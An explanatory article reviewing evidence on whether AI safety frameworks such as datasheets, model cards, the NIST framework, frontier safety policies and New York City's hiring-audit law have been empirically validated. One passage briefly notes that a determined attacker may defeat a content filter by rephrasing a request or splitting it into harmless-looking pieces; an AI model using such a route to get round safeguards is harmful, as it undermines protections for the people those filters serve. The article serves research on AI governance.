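# Why proposed AI safety frameworks are rarely tested empirically

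## Safety frameworks and what it means to validate one

An AI safety framework is a documented set of steps, criteria or commitments for an organisation to follow so that its AI systems cause less harm. Such harms range from a hiring model marking down women to a chatbot helping someone build a weapon. Governments, standards bodies, companies and academic researchers have written hundreds of these documents. Validating a framework means checking a claim about it against evidence, but that claim varies. People who call a framework validated may mean only that experts approved of it, or they may mean that fewer people came to harm.

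### The main kinds of framework

Statements of ethical principle are the most general kind of safety framework. A well-known example is the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists among guidelines too general to act on. These documents commit the reader to values such as autonomy or justice but give developers little help in deciding what to do differently.

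Documentation templates and checklists are more concrete. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) bases its template on the datasheet that accompanies every electronic component. The people who build a dataset answer written questions about why they built it, what it contains, how they collected it and what others should use it for. Model cards document trained models in much the same way.

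Management standards cover the organisation as a whole. The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), published jointly by two international standards bodies, sets out the requirements for an "AI management system" within an organisation. A company can have an auditor certify that it meets these requirements, according to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023).

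The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, defines a safety case roughly as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. A developer might argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks the biological knowledge to help a novice make a pathogen, and support each step of the argument with test results. The method comes from older industries such as nuclear power.

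A frontier safety framework is a policy in which the developer of a highly capable general-purpose model links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. These frameworks date from 2023. They usually consist of if-then commitments, in which the company promises to take a certain precaution if tests show that a model can do a certain thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2, as one example. That framework requires security controls and safeguards for a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. If a model could open unprecedented new routes, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until the safeguards meet a stricter standard. Sixteen developers promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish such policies.

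Researchers do not agree on what to call a "framework". Kuehnert and colleagues reserve the word for overarching guidelines and call practical instruments "tools". *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) also counts datasheets and workshop guides as tools. The label matters little when assessing evidence, because a template and a management standard both depend on people carrying out a written procedure.

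### How a framework differs from a safeguard

A safeguard is a specific measure on a model or its use, such as a limit on who gets access or a filter that blocks dangerous answers. An engineer can measure a filter's block rate in an afternoon. She sends the model a set of harmful and innocent requests, once with the filter on and once with it off, and counts how many of each get through. This compares the same model with and without the safeguard, which any test of an effect needs to do. It does not show how well the filter would work against a determined attacker, who may rephrase a request or split it into harmless-looking pieces.

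Nobody can switch a framework on and off, because it takes effect only through the people who carry it out. Simons and Broniatowski (2026) write in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, "Frameworks do not govern AI systems. Organizations do." For an if-then commitment to lead to a filter, staff have to run the capability tests and report the results candidly, and someone with authority has to agree that the model has crossed the threshold. Engineers then have to build the filter, and nobody above them may waive it to meet a launch date. People can fail at any of these points without any change to the document.

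An effective filter is poor evidence that the framework requiring it works, because the company might have installed the same filter anyway to satisfy its customers or lawyers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks, but calls the effectiveness of frontier safety frameworks uncertain.

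### Seven claims behind the word "validated"

Kuehnert and colleagues reviewed 226 responsible-AI tools and accepted a hypothetical case study, an experiment, a pilot programme or a report of real-world use as validation. Only 36.3% of the tools came with any of these, and the four types of validation support very different conclusions.

A dataset documentation template helps separate the claims because one of its purposes is narrow. Gebru and colleagues want datasheets to help people avoid accidentally misusing a dataset. They cite failures such as commercial programs that guessed gender from photographs, which made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33% on darker-skinned women. A developer who knew whose faces were missing from a dataset might have chosen another one.

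Berman and colleagues describe how such a template is supposed to work as a chain of conditions. If dataset makers use the template to record a dataset's relevant characteristics, and if practitioners read that record before deciding to use the data, then practitioners will train models only on data that suits the task. The table lists the seven testable claims about the template, from the furthest from harm to the nearest.

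| Claim | Exact meaning | What would establish it for the dataset template |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Relevant experts judge that the framework would work if people followed it | Independent experts agree that the questions would bring out the facts behind known cases of misuse |
| Usability | The intended users can apply the framework easily | Data scientists complete the template, and others interpret it correctly, without undue time or help |
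| Adoption | Organisations say they use the framework, or visibly do | A count of companies or repositories whose datasets carry a completed template |
| Compliance | An organisation does what the framework it has adopted requires | Inspectors check templates against the data itself, and confirm that teams read them before choosing data |
| Efficacy | The framework produces the intended change under favourable, controlled conditions | In a randomised experiment, participants with the template reject an unsuitable dataset more often than those without it |
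| Effectiveness | Use of the framework causes the intended change in ordinary practice | Across several companies, teams with the template train fewer models on unsuitable data than comparable teams without it |
| Harm reduction | People suffer less harm than they would have without the framework | Fewer people lose a loan, a job or their liberty to models trained on unsuitable data |

The definitions of usability, efficacy and effectiveness follow Berman and colleagues, who use effectiveness to mean either a change in how developers work or a change in how their systems affect people. The table separates the two because a changed decision is only an intermediate outcome, and a study can establish it without measuring harm.

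### Why no claim implies the next

Experts can judge a framework by reading it. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes doing this for frontier safety frameworks, with grades from A to F. Graders would check whether a clear causal path connects the framework's parts to its goal, whether empirical evidence supports that path, and whether experts find it credible. The rubric ranks expert agreement below empirical evidence because experts may be biased. It also uses "effectiveness" to mean how well a framework would contain risk *if adhered to*, which is plausibility in the table's terms. A reader who misses that condition could mistake a good grade for proof that the framework works.

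*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the written frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from established risk-management standards. The median score was 18%, which is good evidence that the documents leave out much of what risk managers in other fields write down. An assessment of documents cannot show that a higher-scoring developer runs a safer company. The paper also states that managing AI risk well may require methods that do not exist yet.

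Experts can approve of a framework that is hard to use in practice. For example, the dozens of questions that an expert admires in a datasheet may make a data scientist with a deadline give up on it.

Usability can conflict with the qualities listed below it in the table. Berman and colleagues point out that many of these tools are meant to interrupt people's usual way of working, so a tool can be pleasant to use because it fails to interrupt anything. Gebru and colleagues, for example, oppose filling in datasheets automatically because they want the makers of a dataset to reflect on what they are doing while they can still change it. Software that completed the whole sheet in a second would do very well in a usability study, but it would remove that reflection, which is one of the two ways the sheet could help. Ease of use also doesn't guarantee adoption. Berman and colleagues note that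 someone who found a template easy in a trial may be unable to get a manager's support for the hours it takes at work.

Signs that a framework has been adopted are easy to find, but they do not show that people use it carefully. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) points to more than 2,000 citations each for the datasheet and model-card papers, and to the use of model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. However, researchers can cite a template without filling one in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to admit no training dataset to a registry without a datasheet, but a registry with this rule may still hold many carelessly completed datasheets.

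Compliance is harder to observe, and for some frameworks it is hard even to define. Gebru and colleagues say that their datasheet questions are neither complete nor prescriptive, and they tell creators to omit whatever does not apply and expect them to modify the rest. Two inspectors could therefore disagree about whether a short datasheet complies. Gebru and colleagues also warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, so an inspector learns very little by checking only that the boxes are filled in. Outsiders have rarely assessed whether developers keep to their frontier safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this to the newness of the frameworks, the scarcity of public information and the lack of standard external audits.

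If an organisation complies, its staff will know more about their data or their model, but the framework still has to affect what they decide. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy organisation, finds that nearly all the goals people set for AI assessments rest on the assumption that detecting a risk will somehow lead an institution to reduce it.

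Simons and Broniatowski explored this step in a simulation. They had a language model, GPT-5.5, play four roles at a consumer lender, from senior executive to system owner, and apply the NIST framework to difficult cases such as an unexplained disparity in lending to a protected group. A language model then scored the 120 responses. The simulated employees mostly turned the framework into sensible tasks for their own roles. Problems arose when a finding had to reach someone with the power to act on it and return as a correction. The overall score was that of the weakest step in this process, so excellent paperwork within a role could not make up for the lack of a route to someone with authority. The simulation cannot show how real lenders behave, and its designers do not offer it as a prediction, but it usefully describes how every employee could comply with a framework without the organisation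 correcting any problems.

An experiment with real people could show that a template changes decisions, at least under good conditions. Berman and colleagues describe the two available designs and their drawbacks. Researchers can bring data scientists into a laboratory and assign the template at random, which deals with differences in expertise between the groups. But the setting is artificial because each participant decides alone, while at work the person who reads the datasheet may not be the one who chooses the data. Researchers can instead follow teams at several companies for months. This setting is real, but a team may avoid a bad dataset because a better one happened to be available, or because management was pressing hard on ethics that year. Evidence of efficacy shows that the template can work, but whether it works at a particular company depends on the people and pressures that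 the laboratory left out.

NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) leaves evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to future work, including ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in AI systems. The benefits NIST expects in the meantime are all organisational, such as better awareness of risk and explicit processes for go/no-go decisions on deployment. A company could gain all of these benefits and still approve every deployment.

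Even when a safety framework changes a decision, the amount of harm may stay the same. A team that rejects a face dataset because its datasheet shows too few dark-skinned people may buy another dataset with the same gap and no datasheet. A competitor may use the rejected dataset. Datasheets may also work well on minor problems, which people are happy to fix, but have no effect on the lucrative application that causes most of the harm.

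### Two hard cases

If every team in a company fills in its datasheets accurately and reads them before choosing data, but picks the data it would have picked anyway, adoption and compliance are perfect but the framework has had no effect. This can happen because the company was already careful or because the framework demands so little. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue that OpenAI's policy demands too little. They conclude that it requests evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks, encourages the release of systems with "Medium" capabilities for enabling severe harm, and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones. If they are right, OpenAI could follow its policy without changing any of its releases. However, their evidence is the wording of the policy, and a company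 may well do more than its policy requires.

A framework may affect a company's decisions even if they look the same before and after the company adopts it. For example, competition might have led the company to drop its safety tests that year if the written commitment had not made this too embarrassing. Measuring the framework's effect therefore requires comparing what the company did with what it would have done without the framework, and a record of its past conduct does not show the latter. A framework with no effect on decisions might also give outsiders accurate information about a company's data. That would support a claim about transparency, which someone would have to test separately.

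A hypothetical team plans to gather photographs of strangers' faces from the web and sell a recognition system to the police. As Gebru and colleagues recommend, the team reads the datasheet questions before collecting anything, including whether the people in the data consented, whether they can withdraw, and whether anyone has analysed the likely impact on them. Nobody has a decent answer, so the team drops the project without completing a datasheet. If the team would otherwise have gone ahead, the template changed a decision in ordinary practice, and a more important one than most completed datasheets will affect. A researcher measuring adoption or compliance would still count this case as a failure. To show that the template is effective in general, she would need many such teams and a comparison group. To show that it reduced harm, she would also need to know whether another company built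 the system instead.

So the table orders the claims by how close they are to harm, and a framework can succeed at a later claim after failing an earlier one. A study that samples published datasets and grades their datasheets will miss the abandoned project, because that project left no dataset to sample. To find it, a researcher would have to start with the projects that teams proposed and follow each one to release or cancellation.

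## How many frameworks have been tested

Berman and colleagues found no central register of responsible-AI tools or their evaluations. Estimates of how many frameworks have been tested therefore come from literature reviews. These reviews covered different parts of the literature and had different inclusion criteria, so their figures don't all measure the same thing.

### The supply of recommendations

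*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) lists 831 actions that 13 widely discussed documents recommend for making risks from AI less likely or less harmful. The documents include government guidance, academic reports, a draft European code of practice and a California bill. The team started from documents they already knew, followed up the references, and searched for further work by prominent authors and organisations.

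| Category | Examples | Mitigations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | Testing and auditing, data governance, monitoring after release | 295 | 36% |
| Governance and oversight | Risk management, board oversight, rules for release decisions | 248 | 30% |
| Transparency and accountability | Risk disclosure, documentation, incident reporting | 171 | 21% |
| Technical and security | Protection of model weights, content filters, alignment methods | 101 | 12% |
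| Unclassified | "Avoiding hype", safety culture | 16 | 2% |

The 831 mitigations probably represent far fewer different ideas. The figures for the individual documents add up to exactly 831, so a measure that five documents recommend apparently counts five times. NIST's guidance on generative AI, with 203 mitigations, and the British government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, with 170, together supply 45% of the total.

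Only about an eighth of the recommendations are technical or security measures, which engineers can test most easily. Most of the others are procedures for people in an organisation to follow. Four of the 13 documents do not link their measures to particular risks, and Saeri and colleagues note that this makes the measures harder to evaluate. To test whether a measure works, a researcher has to know which risk it should reduce.

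Vague wording causes a similar problem. All 13 documents recommend some form of risk management, and 125 of the mitigations fall under that heading, from hazard analysis to checks on suppliers. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier web version of the scan by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, warned that an organisation could take nearly any action on AI risk and believe, or claim, that it was doing risk management. If almost anything satisfies a requirement, an inspector can rarely find that a company has broken it.

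The scan by Saeri and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much there is to test, but they did not assess whether any of the 831 measures work.

### The widest count of testing

Kuehnert and colleagues produced the most useful figure for how much testing is done. They searched Google Scholar and Scopus, an index of academic literature, for combinations of phrases such as "responsible AI" and "AI assurance", and took the top 100 papers for each combination. After removing duplicates, they had 1,313 papers. Five of these were earlier reviews, so they also added the tools those reviews listed. They then dropped papers on other subjects, such as the use of AI in financial auditing, which left 416.

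The final sample contained 226 tools. To be included, a tool had to make clear who should use it or which stage of development it addressed, and it had to provide a concrete method, such as code, a questionnaire or a detailed guide. Its creators also had to have designed it for responsible AI. The reviewers found that creators mentioned any validation for only 82 of the tools (36.3%).

Kuehnert and colleagues report 82 validated tools and 151 unvalidated ones, which add up to 233, not their stated total of 226. The 151 is almost certainly the error, so the validated share of 36.3% can stand. They give the unvalidated share as 63.7%, which matches 144 tools, and 144 and 82 make 226. Their other percentages also support the figure of 82. For example, they report that exactly half of the validated tools address data collection. Half of 82 is 41, but if 151 of the 226 tools were unvalidated,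 75 would be validated, and half of 75 is not a whole number.

The 36.3% figure is generous, though, because it includes tools whose only validation was a hypothetical case study or a test of their code. In a hypothetical case study, the creators show how someone would use the tool on an example they chose. This can help a reader understand the tool, but it is hard to see how the tool could fail when the same people design it, pick the example and decide the outcome. Model cards count as validated because their creators included two such examples. Kuehnert and colleagues cite later research which found that the template's emphasis on accuracy leads people to overlook other harms, including ones that matter more to the communities a model affects. Datasheets for datasets also count as validated, because they were piloted in the real world. Both templates count equally toward the 36.3%, and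 Kuehnert and colleagues don't say how many of the 82 tools had each type of evidence.

The choice of sample also raises the figure. The reviewers excluded purely conceptual papers and high-level guidance, such as a statement that organisations should consider fairness. People who write such documents rarely test them, so the share for all published frameworks is very likely below 36.3%. If none of the 190 papers removed between the 416 and the 226 contained any validation, the share for the 416 would be about 20%, which is a rough lower limit. The real figure is probably higher, because the reviewers removed some papers for unrelated reasons, such as covering only a single method for explaining a model's outputs, and papers of that kind often report experiments.

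One rule, by contrast, lowers the figure. Kuehnert and colleagues looked only at each tool's own documentation, so they missed any tests that outsiders carried out later. They acknowledge that such studies exist and cite three. The 36.3% is therefore the share of tools whose creators reported a check, and the share that anyone has checked must be somewhat higher.

It is also unclear how consistently the reviewers applied the "validated" label. Two of them independently labelled a small subset of the tools. They report good agreement on the stage of development (0.883, where 1 is perfect) and the intended user (0.824), but give no agreement score for validation. That label may well have been the hardest to apply, because the reviewers had to decide whether a worked illustration was a case study or just an explanation.

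The 82 validated tools are mostly for technical staff. Their intended users include developers in 78.0% of cases, organisational leaders in 18.3%, and the communities that an AI system affects in 9.8%. The low share for leaders partly reflects how few tools are written for them, validated or not. Still, only 15 validated tools are intended for leaders, who decide whether to release a system.

### What the evaluations consist of

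Kuehnert and colleagues counted evaluations but did not examine them closely. Berman and colleagues had already done so for a much smaller sample. Between October and December 2022, they gathered 243 tools from earlier reviews and a search of the ACM Digital Library, a large collection of computing research. They removed 98, including 35 that were only mathematical formulas or algorithms and 17 that were only high-level principles. They chose 27 of the remaining 145 tools and read in full the 37 publications that described them. Ten of the 27 were software toolkits, six were documentation templates or similar, and five were guides for running workshops.

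The table shows the methods they found. One publication can appear in several rows.

| Method | What it involves | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop | A group tries the tool in an organised session | 9 |
| Worked example | The creators demonstrate the tool on a sample problem | 7 |
| Follow-up survey | Participants answer questions after a workshop or trial | 7 |
| Illustrative case study | The creators describe a case in which someone used the tool | 4 |
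| Personal experience | The creators report on using the tool themselves | 3 |
| Standalone survey | People answer questions outside any trial | 3 |
| Think-aloud interview | Users say what they are thinking as they work with the tool | 3 |
| Contextual inquiry | Researchers watch and question users during a task | 2 |
| Focus group | A group discusses the tool | 2 |
| Other interviews | Interviews of an unspecified type | 2 |

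For 13 of the 37 publications, the table lists only a worked example, a case study or the creators' own experience as methods. In at least 15 others, people tried the tool or gave their views on it. The table has no row for controlled experiments, or for comparisons between teams that used a tool and teams that did not.

Usability studies can reveal serious problems. In one, almost half the participants could not correctly interpret a model's behavior from the tool alone. People who misread a tool are unlikely to make better decisions with it, so a cheap usability study can sometimes save the expense of a larger study.

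A good result is harder to interpret, because the tests resemble ordinary work only in some respects. Researchers often described their tasks as "realistic" or "real world", but many used the same few public datasets, such as American census records from 1994 or data from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In four publications, all the participants came from the large technology company where the researchers worked, and three others recruited mainly computer science students. In one study, the researchers tried to include teamwork by telling each participant that they were deciding for their team and giving them a notebook of analysis by an imaginary colleague, but participants never had to persuade a manager.

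Only four of the 37 publications discuss effectiveness directly, and two of those do not test it. One claims that a workshop guide has a societal impact because it is effective, and the other notes that usability measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed. The remaining two study what they call "initial effectiveness", one through a classroom case study and the other through a series of pilot workshops. Both settings are closer to the favourable conditions of an efficacy test than to ordinary practice.

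These counts can't be used to estimate what fraction of all tools have been evaluated. Berman and colleagues chose the 27 tools to cover many types, sectors and stages of development, so a rare type could get as much space in the sample as a common one. They also tried to pick widely adopted tools, which probably attract more research than obscure ones, so the sample would look better evaluated than the field. The sample is still good evidence of what an evaluation usually consists of, and even the prominent tools in it had so little evidence of effectiveness.

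### Frontier safety frameworks and later reviews

Neither count covers frontier safety frameworks. Berman and colleagues finished their search before developers began publishing these policies in 2023, and Kuehnert and colleagues excluded anything written for a single organisation, as these policies are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the policies' effectiveness uncertain and gives no rate of testing either. There are so few of these policies that reviewers could easily examine them all, but they lack information from inside the companies.

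*Toward Effective AI Governance* (Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues, 2025), a review of earlier reviews, calls for more empirical validation of governance practices. One researcher screened 55 articles from two computing libraries and kept nine. The team then asked which frameworks, principles, organisational practices and stakeholders these nine reviews discuss. None of the questions was about testing, so the call for validation is a reasonable impression from reading the literature, but it is not a measure of how many frameworks have been tested.

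The review by Ribeiro and colleagues is also an example of how a practice can gain a reputation for being effective without evidence. They report that the literature describes AI governance committees as effective and recommend such practices to companies, but give no results from any company that set up a committee. Someone who reads only the newest review could easily mistake this repeated recommendation for a finding.

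### A claim of "near-zero correlation"

*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026), a review of 130 studies, concludes that AI governance is "procedurally mature but scientifically immature", which fits the evidence above. It also makes the much stronger claim that objective safety outcomes have a "near-zero correlation" with the paperwork that frameworks such as the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 produce. If that were true, it would be the most important finding in this literature, because the lack of tests leaves open whether frameworks work, while a correlation near zero would be evidence that they don't, or at least that their paperwork doesn't.

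Calculating such a correlation requires a set of organisations or systems, a score for each one's paperwork, and a measure of its safety, such as the number of harmful incidents. Amin and colleagues give no correlation coefficient and don't say how many organisations or systems they compared or how they measured paperwork or safety, so their claim should not be treated as a finding. Just before making it, they complain that most of the literature evaluates governance by its procedures, such as whether a company produced a model card or held a committee meeting. If so, most of their 130 studies contain no safety outcomes to correlate with paperwork.

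The article's inconsistent figures are another reason for caution. The text reports 4,286 records retrieved, 2,914 of them unique, but a table of the same searches lists 589 and 518. The article also gives two explanations for why the reviewers rejected 388 reports after reading them in full. One is that the reports were excluded for their content, including 118 that proposed a framework or design with no empirical validation. The other is that they scored too low for quality, with 286 rated moderate and 102 poor. The figure of 118 would have been useful here, but the two explanations can hardly both be right as they stand.

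Amin and colleagues respond to the lack of testing by proposing another framework. It gives each model a score out of 100, called the Moral Check Index, and requires at least 80 for release. They illustrate the framework with a completed scorecard on which a model passes with 83.2. They leave it to future researchers to compare incidents and harm between systems that go through such checks and those that do not.

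### How the share falls as the definition tightens

How many frameworks have been tested depends mostly on what counts as a test. The first row of the table uses the loosest definition and covers a broad sample. The other rows cover the small sample that Berman and colleagues picked by hand.

| What counts as a test | Best available count | Main weakness of the count |
|---|---|---|
| The creators mention any check, even a hypothetical case | 82 of 226 tools (36.3%) | Excludes conceptual papers and misses later tests by outsiders |
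| A publication discusses effectiveness directly | 4 of 37 publications | Not a random sample, and discussion is not a test |
| A publication studies effectiveness | 2 of 37 publications | Not a random sample, and the settings were a classroom and pilot workshops |
| A publication measures whether people suffered less harm | None described among the 37 | Not a random sample, and the search ended in 2022 |

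Nobody has published the share of tools tested for effectiveness or harm reduction in a sample as broad as the one Kuehnert and colleagues assembled. Reviewers could calculate it by recording what each check of the 82 validated tools measured, who took part and whether there was a comparison group. This would take far less work than assembling the sample did, but it would still miss what companies have learned from private evaluations of their own tools. Berman and colleagues deliberately excluded such evaluations because a regulator or company choosing a tool can use only public evidence.

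## What adoption and compliance studies show

Outsiders can't see a company's private evaluations, but they can collect public evidence of adoption, such as a model card on a website, an audit report on a careers page or a published safety policy. Researchers have therefore studied adoption and compliance on a large scale, in one case across millions of documents. None of these studies measures a framework's effects, though some come closer than others.

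### Model cards on Hugging Face

The largest counts are of model cards, because developers publish them next to their models on Hugging Face. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) counted the cards as they stood in October 2022, and *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) counted them as they stood in July 2024. The most recent count, in *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), is from September 2026.

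| Date | Models on Hugging Face | Models with a card | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 74,970 | 32,111 | 42.8% |
| July 2024 | 765,973 | 461,181 | 60.2% |
| September 2026 | 3,030,698 | 2,012,244 | 66.4% |

The share of models with a card has risen by half while the number of models has grown fortyfold, which is a success for a voluntary template. Users also come across cards more often than the table suggests. In 2022, models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

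However, a "card" in these counts is any file with the right name. Hugging Face will not run a demonstration app without this file, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found it in 99.5% of the apps. Making the file compulsory evidently gets people to create it, but getting them to write about risks is harder.

Liang and colleagues searched the 2022 model cards for the sections a full card should contain. They found a section on training in 74.3% of the cards, but one on limitations in only 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%. Only 2.0% had a section on environmental impact, and model-building software had apparently written about 85% of those sections automatically. Limitations sections were more common among the hundred most downloaded models, but still appeared in only 39% of their cards.

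Rao and colleagues searched the 461,181 cards from 2024 for any section on risks, limitations, bias, misuse or similar topics, and found that 64,116 (14%) had one. In 52,983 of those, the developer had left the template's request for risk information in place of an answer. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, had anything substantive in the section.

In addition, 96% of the risk sections exactly duplicated another card's. This is weaker evidence of carelessness than the untouched templates are, because many models on the site are slightly altered versions of other models, and someone who adapts a model can reasonably copy its warnings. Still, the share of cards with a distinct risk section fell from 1.0% (322 of 32,111) in 2022 to 0.6% (2,672 of 461,181) in 2024. Developers mostly described technical risks, such as bias, and paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common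 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms.

Newer figures look similar. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 98,000 Hugging Face models and reports a statement of technical limitations for 16.7% of them and a safety risk assessment for 9.8%. These may be underestimates, because the method probably missed some of what developers had written. The study found no statement of intended use for any model, although Liang and colleagues easily found sections on uses.

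The European Union's AI Act has made some of this documentation mandatory for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine those who don't comply since 2 August 2026. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected what people had posted on Hugging Face up to a month after the fines became possible, including over four million cards and more than 70 million notes on changes to files. They found about 1,570 genuine mentions of the Act. Most of the cards that mentioned it claimed compliance or assigned responsibility to someone, often the user, but few explained how the developer complied.

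However, failing to mention the Act is poor evidence of noncompliance, because a developer can publish everything the Act requires without naming it. Most models on the site are probably not general-purpose, and providers of free open-source models without systemic risk need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Some cards stated that the Act did not apply to the model, and an outsider often can't tell whether that is right.

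These counts don't cover the people who are supposed to read the cards, but Liang and colleagues also tested whether cards change what users do. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with sparse cards or none. The team compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models they left alone. Subtracting the change in the untouched models from the change in the treated ones removes anything that affected both, such as a general rise in traffic.

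Liang and colleagues added the cards in two batches a week apart, with different results. In the later batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the untouched models. In the earlier batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the untouched models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. But the three weeks after the later batch also included Thanksgiving, and the comparison with untouched models should have removed any holiday slump, so it is safer to treat the result as unsettled.

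Downloads are also the wrong outcome to measure when testing a safety claim. A card that honestly describes a model's limitations should deter people who would have used the model for something it does badly. A rise in downloads shows that cards attract users. To learn whether cards prevent misuse, a researcher would have to know what each user wanted the model for and whether the card changed that user's choice.

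### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 made a safety procedure compulsory. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions has had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or how often it gives them a score above the median, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

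The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool rejects nearly all black applicants can comply by publishing that fact, although it might then face a lawsuit under other laws. Full compliance would therefore not show that discrimination had fallen. The theory behind the law is that job seekers will use the figures to avoid unfair employers, and that employers will respond by buying fairer tools.

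In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

The data don't establish that 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different legal duties, depending on how each describes its decision-making. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies, and nobody outside can see that judgement.

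A missing report may therefore be innocent. The employer may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It may also email its notices to candidates. But the employer may never have heard of the law, or may have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but any number of the 373 without a visible report, from none to all, could have been in breach.

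Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fines for ignoring the law come to at most $547,500 a year, while a published audit with bad figures could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. If employers with bad figures tend not to publish them, the published audits will make the tools look better than they are.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for much longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and examined all 44 reports they found, which came from 31 organisations and covered 116 separate audits. They found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, whereas Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the ratios in their 13 distinct reports were above 0.8. The results differ mostly because the first figure counts audits and the second counts individual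 ratios. Those 13 reports contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each, so even if only 4% are low, an average report will have about one.

Missing data is a bigger problem than either figure suggests. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants are of unknown sex, and all of them might be women, the women's true selection rate lies between these limits:

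selected women ÷ (known women + x) and (selected women + x) ÷ (known women + x)

Suppose that 50 more people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool selected all 50, the ratio would rise to 1.2. By this method, the true ratio could be below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

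Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows test data when an employer has too little real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such an audit cannot show how the tool affects anyone, but it counts towards adoption as much as a careful audit does.

Gerchick and colleagues also could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, so the missing reports too could be either breaches or exemptions. In 86% of the audits, they could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose. This is better evidence of a breach, because an employer that publishes an audit under the law has normally accepted that the law applies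 to it.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller audited the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection on its enforcement of the AI hiring law. The law firm DLA Piper summarises the findings in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

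The small number of complaints and violations on record is weak evidence of how well employers comply. The Comptroller's 17 findings are only potential problems, and several may concern one company. But the comparison is a good test of the inspection, because the companies were the same and only the inspector changed. It can't help with employers that published nothing. For those, the more useful change may be the department's new commitment to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, because an inspector who watches a recruiter use a tool can judge whether the law covers it.

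No one knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, and Wright and colleagues argue that its design prevents researchers from finding out. The city ordered a study through New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), but that study is about how algorithmic tools affect employees. A study of the audit law would need hiring outcomes from before and after July 2023, both for employers the law covers and for similar employers it doesn't.

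### Company promises and written policies

The developers of the most advanced models have mostly made voluntary promises. From 2023 onwards, leading AI companies signed eight commitments at the White House on matters such as testing and security. In 2025, researchers scored the signatories on what they had publicly done by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%.

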